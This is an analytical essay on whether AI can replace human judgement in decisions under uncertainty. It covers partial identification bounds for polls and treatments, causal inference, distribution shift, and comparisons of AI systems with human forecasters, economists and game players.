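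When some people do not answer a question, only a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing values can fill the gap. Official records, for example, might show the incomes of people who refuse to state them. The most common assumption, called "missing at random", is that people who did not answer resemble people with the same recorded characteristics who did. A program can then fill each gap with a value from similar people, a method called imputation. The completed table looks as though nothing was missing, but the imputed values may be wrong if the assumption is false.

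### How much to assume

According to the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which Manski stated in 2003, a researcher who makes more such assumptions gets a sharper conclusion, but other people have less reason to believe it.

This law underlies Dominitz and Manski's view that a decision maker shows intelligence by drawing up a realistic list of possible states of the world. She can make the list too short by treating an unsupported belief as settled, which they call "incredible certitude". She may then reject an action that would have been best in a state she left out. She can also make the list too long by ignoring credible information, like a "nihilist", and go on considering actions she had good reason to reject. Fast calculation does not count as intelligence in this sense, since an abacus also speeds up calculation.

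They admit that "realistic" and "credible" are vague. Assigning probabilities does not make these words precise. Probabilities must add up to one, so adding a newly recognised state to the list makes the old ones less probable even if nothing else has changed. This vagueness makes their claim about machines hard to test. A forecaster's error is easy to score once the outcome is known, but nobody has a way to score how realistic a list of possibilities was.

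### Bounds on an unobserved average

It is possible to calculate exactly how much the data reveal without any assumption. Take an outcome that lies between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a voter who prefers Donald Trump and 0 for one who prefers Joe Biden. Let *p* be the share of the population whose outcome a researcher can observe, *m* the average among them, and *u* the average among everyone else. Then:

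overall average = *m* × *p* + *u* × (1 − *p*)

A survey reveals *m* and *p* but nothing about *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in these two extremes gives the bounds:

lowest = *m* × *p*

highest = *m* × *p* + (1 − *p*)

The distance between them is 1 − *p*, the share of the population that is missing. A larger survey with the same response rate does not change it.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this to a poll that the New York Times and Siena College ran from 28 June to 2 July 2024. (Dominitz and Manski's paper on AI dates the same figures to May.) Callers tried more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 interviews, a response rate of about 1.36%. Of the respondents, 49% preferred Trump and 41% Biden, so Trump had 54.4% of those who chose either. The lower bound on his true share is 0.544 × 0.0136 = 0.007.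 The upper bound adds the 0.986 of voters who did not respond, which gives 0.994 when calculated from unrounded figures.

By the usual formula, which covers only random sampling error among people who respond, the poll had a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. With a million respondents the margin would shrink to 0.1 points, but Trump's share could still be anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. A pollster who must publish one number can minimise the largest possible error by choosing the middle of the range. Dominitz and Manski calculate that this poll's result would then be 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

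Few people would believe that Trump had the support of 1% or 99% of voters, so it makes sense to add a weak assumption. Dominitz and Manski favour "bounded variation", which limits how far nonrespondents can differ from respondents. Suppose that supporters of the trailing candidate are less willing to talk to pollsters, so that Trump's support was up to 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents. His share then lies between about 44.5% and 54.4%. The midpoint is 49.5%, with a margin of 5.1 points once sampling error is included, so a fairly modest assumption is enough to turn a clear lead into a tie.

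The 10 points need a source, and one is the record of past polls. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study that compared 4,221 state-level polls with the election results that followed. They warn that such a record helps only if elections stay similar. Still, the record is a different kind of data from the poll itself, and a machine can use it as well as a pollster can.

### Choosing between two treatments

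The same arithmetic applies to medical decisions, as in this invented example of 1,000 patients. Treatment A was given to 600 patients, and 420 of them (70%) recovered. The other 400 got treatment B, and 200 of them (50%) recovered. The hospital wants to know how many would recover if everyone got A, but it never saw how the 400 patients on B would have done on A. The overall recovery rate for A would be 42% (420 out of 1,000) if none of those 400 would have recovered on it, and 82% if all of them would have. For B, 600 outcomes are missing, so the rate lies between 20% and 80%.

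The advantage of A over B could therefore be anything from 0.42 − 0.80 = −0.38 to 0.82 − 0.20 = +0.62. With two treatments and no assumptions, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so no number of records can show which treatment is better.

The extreme cases are far-fetched, but milder ones cause the same problem. Suppose the doctors gave A mainly to patients who were likely to recover anyway. Perhaps 90% of the patients on A would also have recovered on B, while only 20% of the patients on B would have recovered on A. Given to everyone, A would cure 50% of patients and B would cure 74%, yet the hospital's records would be the same.

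Bounded variation also helps here. The hospital can assume a limit on how much recovery rates would have differed between the patients who got a treatment and those who did not, if all of them had got it.

| Largest difference the hospital allows | Recovery if everyone gets A | Recovery if everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 42–82% | 20–80% |
| 30 points | 58–82% | 32–68% |
| 10 points | 66–74% | 44–56% |
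| None (missing at random) | 70% | 50% |

A is certain to be better as long as the difference between the two groups of patients is below 20 points, the gap between their recovery rates in the records. If the difference could be larger, B might be better. To conclude that A is better, the hospital no longer has to assume that the groups were identical, only that they differed by less than 20 points.

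The doctors who chose the treatments may know whether 20 points is plausible. If they saved A for younger patients, they should expect a large difference. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin urged his colleagues to ask far more often why data are missing. Doctors are well placed to answer that question, but a machine could use their reasons too if they wrote them down.

### Deciding without probabilities

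The hospital must treat its next patient even if it accepts none of these assumptions. Economists speak of ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, when a decision maker has a list of possible states but no well-founded probabilities for them. Maximin and minimax regret are rules for deciding in this situation.

In the example without assumptions, maximin favours A, because A's worst-case recovery rate is 0.42 and B's is 0.20. Minimax regret also favours A, because a hospital that chooses A loses at most 0.38 compared with the better choice, while one that chooses B could lose 0.62.

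The rules can also disagree. Suppose an earlier trial had shown that B cures exactly 50% of such patients. Under maximin, the hospital would switch to B, because A might cure only 42%. Under minimax regret, it would stay with A, whose cure rate could be at most 8 percentage points lower than B's but up to 32 points higher. Whether the hospital should protect its patients against the worst outcome or against the largest missed opportunity depends on its values, which are not in the records.

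If the hospital can divide its patients between the treatments, the minimax-regret choice is to use both. In the case without the earlier trial, when a share *q* of patients gets A, the hospital loses up to *q* × 0.38 if B is better and up to (1 − *q*) × 0.62 if A is better. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 0.62, and the maximum regret falls from 0.38 to about 0.24. If the hospital also assigns the treatments at random, it is running a randomised trial, which will produce the kind of data that the old records lacked.

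A computer can apply any of these rules instantly, but decision theory does not determine which one to use.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Computer scientists have a more general result about what observation can reveal. They sort questions about cause and effect into three levels, a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) calls the levels "seeing", "doing" and "imagining". In the hospital, a question about seeing is how often patients who got A recovered, and the answer is 70%. A question about doing is how many patients would recover if the hospital gave everyone A. A question about imagining is whether a particular patient who died on B would have lived on A.

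Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to questions about doing and imagining. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) briefly states this result, called the causal hierarchy theorem. The two hospital stories are an example of what it implies, since their records are identical but the truths about A and B are opposite.

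Experiments can show the effect of an action across a group, but often not what would have happened to a particular person under a different action. Suppose a perfect trial found that 70% of patients recover on treatment A and 50% on treatment B. The share of patients who would recover only on A could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and up to 30% might recover only on B. The trial shows that A is the better choice for a group of patients when the hospital knows nothing more about them, but a family whose relative died on B cannot learn from it whether A would have saved that person.

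Researchers can sometimes infer the effects of an action from observations, without an experiment, if they add assumptions in the form of a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes the central challenge of the field as finding out when and how this is possible. In the simplest case, the hospital knows that only age influences both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patient's recovery. It can then compare A with B within each age group and average the results over all patients. But the records do not prove that age is the only such influence. The theorem applies to anyone who looks at the data, so a doctor with only the same records is in the same position as a machine.

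### Whether people do any better

Dominitz and Manski conclude that current kinds of AI will not develop credible assumptions about missing data better than people do. They base this mostly on published machine learning research, where they found that researchers delete incomplete records, weight the remaining ones or impute the missing values, much as statisticians have long done, and usually assume that data are missing at random. They found nobody who used weaker assumptions and reported a range of possible results.

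They also reject the belief that very large datasets make the usual assumption safe. Rubin argued in 1977 that it becomes more plausible as researchers record more background facts about each person. Manski answered in 2007 that there is no general reason to expect this, and that an extra fact can even make a true assumption false. Wages are economists' standard example of data that are not missing at random. People take a job only if it pays more than the least they would accept, so unobserved wages differ from those in the data, however much a survey records about the people who don't work.

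All this is good evidence about the habits of a research field but weaker evidence about what the systems can do, because the habits came from people. Dominitz and Manski name no feature of machine learning that would stop a program from reporting a range, and the calculations in the hospital example take only a few lines of code.

If machines only match people on these questions, the premise that they will predict better in every domain is false, but that alone is no reason to keep a person in the decision. To be needed, people would have to do better than machines at least some of the time, and their record with missing data is poor. On 13 May 2024 the New York Times ran the headline "Trump Leads in Five Key States" above an article on polls with a response rate of about 1%. According to Dominitz and Manski, the article mentioned the response rate only briefly near the end and did not discuss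 the bias it could cause. Econometricians and statisticians have also disagreed since the 1970s about when data are missing at random.

Dominitz and Manski concede that they might be wrong about the future. They do not know what companies are doing in secret, and they think AI might one day develop "a new paradigm" for decisions under uncertainty that no human can now imagine, just as people in the 19th century could not have understood relativity. They firmly believe that the current path will not lead to one. A new paradigm might settle which decision rule to use, but it could not narrow the bounds, because these follow from arithmetic. A superintelligence with only the 1,000 records would also find that A cures between 42% and 82% of patients. It would need other knowledge or new evidence to narrow that range.

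Language models contain a great deal of information that is not in a hospital's records. But *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested how well a limited number of models reproduce correlations from large population surveys, called for better "statistical fidelity" and questioned recent attempts to improve causal estimates with such models. Even a model that had memorized every survey perfectly would have learned mostly about observed correlations rather than the effects of interventions.

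### Machines that design studies and run experiments

A machine that can intervene is in a much better position than one that only reads records. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and hospital wards, whose output had dropped. An AI agent had 15 experiments to find a remedy. It could set any of about 25 controls as it liked and see the results for 400 units at a time. The controls had realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so the agent could not rely on what it had read. In some simulations the available records were a biased selection, and in others the reported outcome differed from the true one.

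GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, did best. In 53% of cases it recommended a remedy that achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement, and in 43% it also explained the cause well enough to pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did both in 17%. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or of those that needed different treatment for different subgroups. Agents struggled partly because they normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Astra could see the whole history, its rate of complete success rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

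A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a remedy in 51% of cases, almost as often as Astra. A machine can therefore get past some identification problems without superintelligence if it is allowed to experiment. Chen and colleagues compared the AI agents with such programs rather than with people, so their results do not show whether a human engineer would have done better. Real systems are also messier than simulated ones.

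When researchers can't run an experiment, they look for chance events that resemble one. One study wanted to find out whether growing up with sisters changes men's views of gender roles. Families differ in many ways, but the sex of a boy's next-younger sibling is close to random, so researchers can treat it as random assignment. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) includes this study among 174 questions taken from published papers and textbooks. GPT-5.3 did not use the random assignment and treated the question as an ordinary comparison with adjustments.

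Over all the questions, the model named the right type of research design 81% of the time but got every detail right only 38% of the time. The second figure understates how well it did. In 28 cases the model chose the right design but gave the effect the wrong technical label, and another 24 errors came from a single textbook dataset. Sawarni and colleagues also accepted only one answer per question, although they concede that several designs may be defensible. The model's numerical estimates fell within the margin of error of the reference answer in 83% of cases.

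Even a correct design of this type can answer a different question from the one that matters. Another study in the same collection tested whether voting once makes people vote again, using a mailing that encouraged people to vote. This design measures the effect only for people who voted because of the mailing. Dominitz and Manski object that such effects are irrelevant to decision making and that researchers study them because they are possible to estimate.

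Designing a whole study from scratch is harder. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) gave language models the background of 744 published social-science studies and asked how they would investigate each policy. The best single language model, GPT-5.1, chose the right statistical model 49.3% of the time. A team of AI agents with separate roles for theory, method and criticism raised overall scores by up to 25%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 with stronger models, so current systems would probably score higher.

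Comparisons with human economists have had opposite results. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) examined 912 papers from a University of Zurich project in which AI systems choose a policy question, find data, design the study and write it up. Human papers won 83% of the direct comparisons. The AI papers were also monotonous, with 74% comparing the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Only 24% of the human papers used this method. Li attributes most of the gap to weaker ideas rather than weaker execution. However, the human papers had already passed the editors of two leading journals, and few hospitals or ministries have researchers of that standard.

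Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports another comparison, by Serafin Grundl, in which three AI agents all ranked above the human researchers. AI models judged both comparisons, and they may have tastes that human experts do not share. The best economists are probably still better than AI at finding clever designs, but these results give no reason to think that the average analyst is.

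There are also experiments that neither people nor machines can run. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* gives the example of putting pregnant women under stress to see how it affects the fetus, which would be wrong whether a doctor or a machine did it. In climate science the obstacle is physical, because the Earth has only one climate history. Several models fit that history reasonably well but forecast very different amounts of warming. In 2021 Manski and two colleagues proposed that policymakers keep all the leading models and use minimax regret to choose a policy.

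## Situations unlike the past

Climate policymakers have to plan for levels of warming for which nobody has measurements. Hospitals and banks face the same problem, called distribution shift, on a smaller scale whenever new cases differ from those their models were trained on. Many people who think human judgement will stay necessary expect it to matter most when this difference is large.

### Three kinds of new situation

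In the mildest case, only the rate of a familiar event changes. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients normally get worse overnight, but during a flu epidemic 30% do. A model from before the epidemic gives one patient a 40% chance of getting worse. If symptoms are the same as before, both among patients who get worse and among those who stay stable, a short calculation corrects the forecast. Before the epidemic, the odds of getting worse were 1 to 9 for patients in general and 2 to 3 for patients with her symptoms, so her symptoms multiplied the odds by 6. The general odds are now 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 6 gives 18 to 7, a chance of 72%. A program can make this correction without human help once it has data on enough recent patients to estimate the new rate.

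The correction fails if the meaning of the records has also changed. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) describes a clinical model that passes its tests and then does worse because the hospital starts serving a new area or its doctors start diagnosing differently. When doctors change how they diagnose, the same entry may describe a different kind of patient, and the hospital has to retrain the model on new cases.

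A situation can also be a new combination of familiar things. The hospital in the earlier example had experience with low oxygen, fever and old age, but not with all three in one patient. Banks before 2008 had plenty of experience with mortgage defaults, but Fauriat notes that their risk models did not include mortgages failing in many regions at once. A learner can get a new combination right if it has learned how the parts affect each other, but will probably get it wrong if it has only learned which combinations are common.

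Prediction is hardest when the outcome is one that nobody had listed. A triage model with only the labels "worse" and "stable" cannot predict that a flood will force the hospital to evacuate. It divides 100% of the probability between those two labels, and training it on a million more patient records would not add a third. In a story that goes back to Bertrand Russell, a turkey is fed every morning and becomes more confident with each meal that it will be fed again. It is most confident just before the farmer kills it for the holiday. The turkey faces Hume's problem of induction, but it also has no category for being killed.

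### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, which they can't. A casino running a roulette table faces risk, while a government wondering whether a new kind of weapon will start a war faces uncertainty. The government can't even try to estimate the probability of an outcome it hasn't thought of.

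Höltgen (2026) makes this division less sharp by arguing, in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, that every probability comes from a method that simplifies the situation and then turns the simplified version into a number. Doctors told Angelina Jolie she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they treated her as a woman with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who put her in a different category could have given her a different number. Even the odds at roulette depend on what the gambler measures. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted where the ball would land better than assuming equal odds for every number, and they used it in casinos.

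What makes a forecast useful, on this view, is calibration. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the forecast probabilities of *n* events, and each *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the forecasts are calibrated when

*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ = *y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ

Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 20 of 100 patients whom a hospital gives a 20% chance of getting worse do get worse. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated within every group of outcomes that matter equally to the decision maker, the policy with the higher expected score will also have the higher actual total. The proof does not show which patients will get worse.

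An unprecedented event belongs to no obvious group of similar events, so nobody can check its probability in isolation. But if a forecaster gives a 20% probability to each of a hundred unrelated one-off events, anyone can count whether about 20 of them happened. Forecasting contests work this way, which makes some of Knight's uncertainty measurable, though only for events that somebody thought to ask about.

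### The frame problem

Forecasters have to decide which facts matter before they can make a forecast. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed a version of this difficulty in programs that reason by logic. Such a program needs information about what an action leaves unchanged, but a list of everything that stays the same would never end. They called this the frame problem. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how any reasoner can tell which facts are relevant.

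Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has deduced that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, is still listing the irrelevant ones when its bomb explodes.

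Language models handle everyday cases like this far better than the logical programs did, because their training text reflects which facts people usually find worth mentioning. Unusual cases are harder. Fauriat describes a circular problem in which an analyst takes measurements to learn how something works, but must already know roughly how it works to choose what to measure. A fact that the analyst leaves out has no effect on the result, not even to widen the margin of error.

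One of Fauriat's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. He blames an analysis that gave too little attention to temperatures below those of earlier flights. This explanation is incomplete, because engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned of the danger the evening before. They had little data but knew that cold stiffens rubber, and managers overruled them.

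The frame problem does not by itself favour people over machines. Fauriat applies it to any reasoner, and thinks that a missing fact can only come from outside, through exploration or another observer. This is a good reason to have a second observer with different information, who could be a person. (Fauriat had Anthropic's Claude write the prose of his article, which warns against automating too much reasoning, and he acknowledges the irony.)

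### The argument that people are needed

The case for people in unfamiliar situations has four premises:

1. Some decisions concern systems that nobody can model accurately.
2. Machines that learn from data do badly when such systems change.
3. People can reason in ways that do not depend on past data.
4. This reasoning leads to better decisions than the machines make.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend the first premise in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They class economies, societies and brains as complex systems, which react to their surroundings and develop new kinds of parts, so equations that describe them now may later fail. They conclude that no computer can model these systems well enough to replace human intelligence. However, a decision maker needs only a better forecast than the alternative, not a complete model of the economy, which people don't have either.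 A few months before ChatGPT came out, they also argued in the book that machines would not master human language.

The second premise is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle. In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), he argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. Influenza, unlike chess, is not stable in this sense. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, missed the start of the swine flu epidemic in the spring of 2009, when flu was out of season. A revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Gigerenzer and colleagues later found that a one-line rule, which uses the most recent official count as the forecast, made smaller errors. This is good evidence against complicated models in a changing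 world. But a computer can also apply the one-line rule, so the finding supports using a simpler program rather than a person.

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg use the Wright brothers as an example for the third premise. They point out that most of the evidence around 1900 was against powered flight. Attempts had failed, and eminent scientists thought it was impossible or very distant. A language model trained only on the texts of the time would have repeated these doubts. The Wrights believed powered flight was possible, split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get the measurements they lacked. They used their theory, which went beyond the existing data, to decide which new data to produce.

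This describes the Wrights well, but most people who hold a belief against the evidence turn out to be wrong. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines also had theories that went beyond their data, and the reasoning that led Le Verrier to Neptune also led him to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. The Wrights differed from these inventors in their experiments, and machines such as the robot Adam can run experiments too.

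Even if all this is right, the fourth premise needs a comparison between people and machines in the same new situations, and a few such comparisons now exist.

### A language model as chief executive

A 2024 experiment at the University of Cambridge seemed to support the whole argument. From February to July, 344 people ran virtual car companies, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). They were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, also played. The game imitated the American car market with real data on sales and on shocks such as Covid-19, and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions in each round. Players tried to raise their company's market value and to avoid being fired by a virtual board for as long as possible.

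In a business simulation game, GPT-4o beat students and bank managers on almost every measure, including profit and product design. Then a simulated pandemic cut demand, and the board fired GPT-4o sooner than any student. heise online's *AI as boss* reports that the model had pushed for short-term growth after its early success, while the best students had grown more carefully and stayed adaptable. The bank managers made the same mistake, and according to TechSpot they lasted longer than GPT-4o but not as long as the students.

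This is weak evidence for a human advantage. The study compared GPT-4o with only the best two students and the best two managers. They were chosen after the game, which favours the humans because some of them probably did well by luck. The managers also failed despite their professional experience, so the advantage may have come from a cautious strategy, which a programmer could ask a model to follow.

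The shock was a known kind of event, because the designers had programmed it into the game and every player in 2024 had lived through the real pandemic. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, thought the model lacked the information to react in time. The result is also dated, because OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

### Forecasting contests

Contests about real events are a better test, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters submit their probabilities. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a company that runs a forecasting website, reported that people still forecast more accurately than AI models. It projected that the models might overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

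By July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie between AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate forecasts. ForecastBench, the institute's contest, combines "dataset questions", which a program writes from series such as share prices, with "market questions", which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May. In July a system from the firm Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first to do so under its developer's name. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate across the whole contest gave a *p*-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large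 about 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with a tie but does not prove one.

The human forecasts in the comparison are out of date. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and admits that it has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is correct. A new round with superforecasters, which the institute planned for autumn 2026, should help settle the question.

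Another problem, raised in a forum post by Dominus (2026), is that forecasters are given the current market price on market questions and can copy it. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough results had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A tie between these two on market questions may therefore show mainly that both are good at recognising when to keep the market price.

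On 5 September an AI won the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest between people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It was the first time an AI had won the contest. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, and others concerned the price of oil and limits on building data centres. Forecasts scored more the closer they were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

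The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. It also offers a plausible explanation for them. People often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long, but an AI can do that analysis. In half an hour it can complete research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Many events that look new belong to a class with a known frequency, which an AI can quickly look up.

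In these contests, the best AI systems now forecast elections, outbreaks and oil prices about as well as very good human forecasters. None of these is stable in Gigerenzer's sense, so the results count against the claim that learning systems do badly outside stable worlds. However, the evidence covers only forecasts a few months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI firm Mantic, thinks people still have an edge in forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

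Decisions also depend on conditional questions, which most forecasting contests leave out. A minister considering a policy, for example, wants to know what will happen if she adopts it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, and that AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted thought AIs had still not caught up with top superforecasters on these questions, but expected gradual improvement.

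Every contest question also comes with its possible answers. Someone has already decided that the hantavirus outbreak is worth asking about, and making that choice is part of the frame problem. Cassi's system writes its own sub-questions, so machines can do this step, but the contests do not score it separately.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions, to measure how quickly a system can learn something new (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible moves. It has to find out what the moves do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people playing for the first time. In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%.

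By September a model had caught up, but its score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two of them on games that the foundation does not publish:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% |
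| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is the same for all companies, so it is the one to use for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large gain. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

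With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of moves among members of the public who completed each level. People can solve all the games, though any one person might not solve them all.

Astra also built a theory and tested it, which is close to what Felin and Holweg consider distinctively human. It wrote down the rules of each game in a shorthand it had invented and used them to plan. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, extended the program when guards and patrols appeared, and checked its predictions against what happened. However, the games' designers had given them rules that players could find.

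ARC-AGI-3's designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also restricted the games to ideas that people have without schooling, such as lasting objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the fact that some things pursue goals. *Schema* (2026) describes how later levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a good test of new combinations of familiar things.

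The benchmark leaves out much of what makes real situations hard. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and some games have an undo button. Most importantly, everything that matters happens on the grid, whereas hospital staff during a flood cannot assume that the decisive fact is in front of them. Practice could also have helped Astra. ARC Prize believes that AI companies' models had absorbed data from its two earlier benchmarks, and OpenAI could have trained Astra on games like the 25 public ones, although the games used for the scores above stayed private.

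### What would show a human advantage

People forecast new situations poorly too. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that simple rules extrapolating past trends had done better than 284 experts, whose political and economic forecasts he had collected for about two decades. Subject knowledge has not always helped in newer contests either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who in 2022 made forecasts about risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, experts in these fields did no better overall than superforecasters.

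AI's progress has surprised people who study it closely. ARC Prize expected that even a model that solved its games would need many more moves than a person. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, its author wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

People may still have an advantage in new situations, but this evidence means that anyone who claims one should have to show it. A fair test would choose the people in advance instead of picking the best four afterwards, give them and the machine the same information, and use a current model with its normal tools. It would also count false alarms, because a manager who prepares for a slump every year will be ready when one comes but will do worse than necessary in the other years.

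The main obstacle to comparing how well people and machines handle shocks is the small number of real ones. If people handled 60% of them well and a machine handled 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 independent shocks for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Real shocks don't happen often enough to provide that many. A simulation can, but it can only include shocks that its designers have thought of.

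Researchers could still test part of the ability to foresee unlisted outcomes. Before a hospital opens a new ward, for example, its staff and an AI system could each list everything that might go wrong. A year later, someone could count how many of the actual problems appeared on each list. The scoring would need to penalize length, since a list could otherwise score well just by being long. If the staff regularly listed actual problems that the AI system had missed, without adding many useless entries, that would be evidence that the hospital needs them for this step.

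## Whether human judgement improves on a better predictor

A person who forecasts worse than a machine can still improve its forecasts by correcting them in the right cases. This contradicts the second premise of the argument for full exclusion, that people add nothing to a prediction once machines predict better. Psychologists were debating a version of this premise before computers were common.

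### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would violate their parole. He picked 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts how Burgess compared these scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

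| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points gave a prediction for every man.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this study and about a dozen others in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that when there are only a few possible outcomes and both have the same data, a formula never predicts worse than an expert's informal judgement and often predicts better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons of formulas with experts. Formulas were clearly better, by about five percentage points or more, in 46% of them. The two were about equal in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006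 review of 48 predictions, experts did better in 10%.

Some formulas that predict about as well as people are not very accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. They recruited 400 non-experts online, showed them short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

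### Why averages favour formulas

Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition. Suppose each person gets a forecast *p*, the outcome *y* is 1 or 0, and a function *S*(*p*, *y*) scores the forecast. Meehl judged forecasters by the average of these scores, just as programmers judge a learned rule by its average loss. Under his rules, people with the same record must get the same forecast, so one can calculate the average separately for each group of people with identical records. If a share *q* of a group has the outcome 1, a forecast *p* earns that group an average of

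*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

This expression depends on the group only through *q*, a rate that anyone can estimate by counting past cases. The best forecast is therefore a statistical rule under any scoring function.

If 30 of 100 patients with identical records will get worse, forecasting 30% for everybody gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, the lowest possible with a single number. A doctor who has a hunch about each patient might instead forecast 10% for half of them and 50% for the rest. If her hunches are unrelated to what happens, her average error is 0.25. She can get below 0.21 only if her higher forecasts tend to go to the patients who will get worse. But then she knows something that is not in the record, which Meehl's comparison does not allow for.

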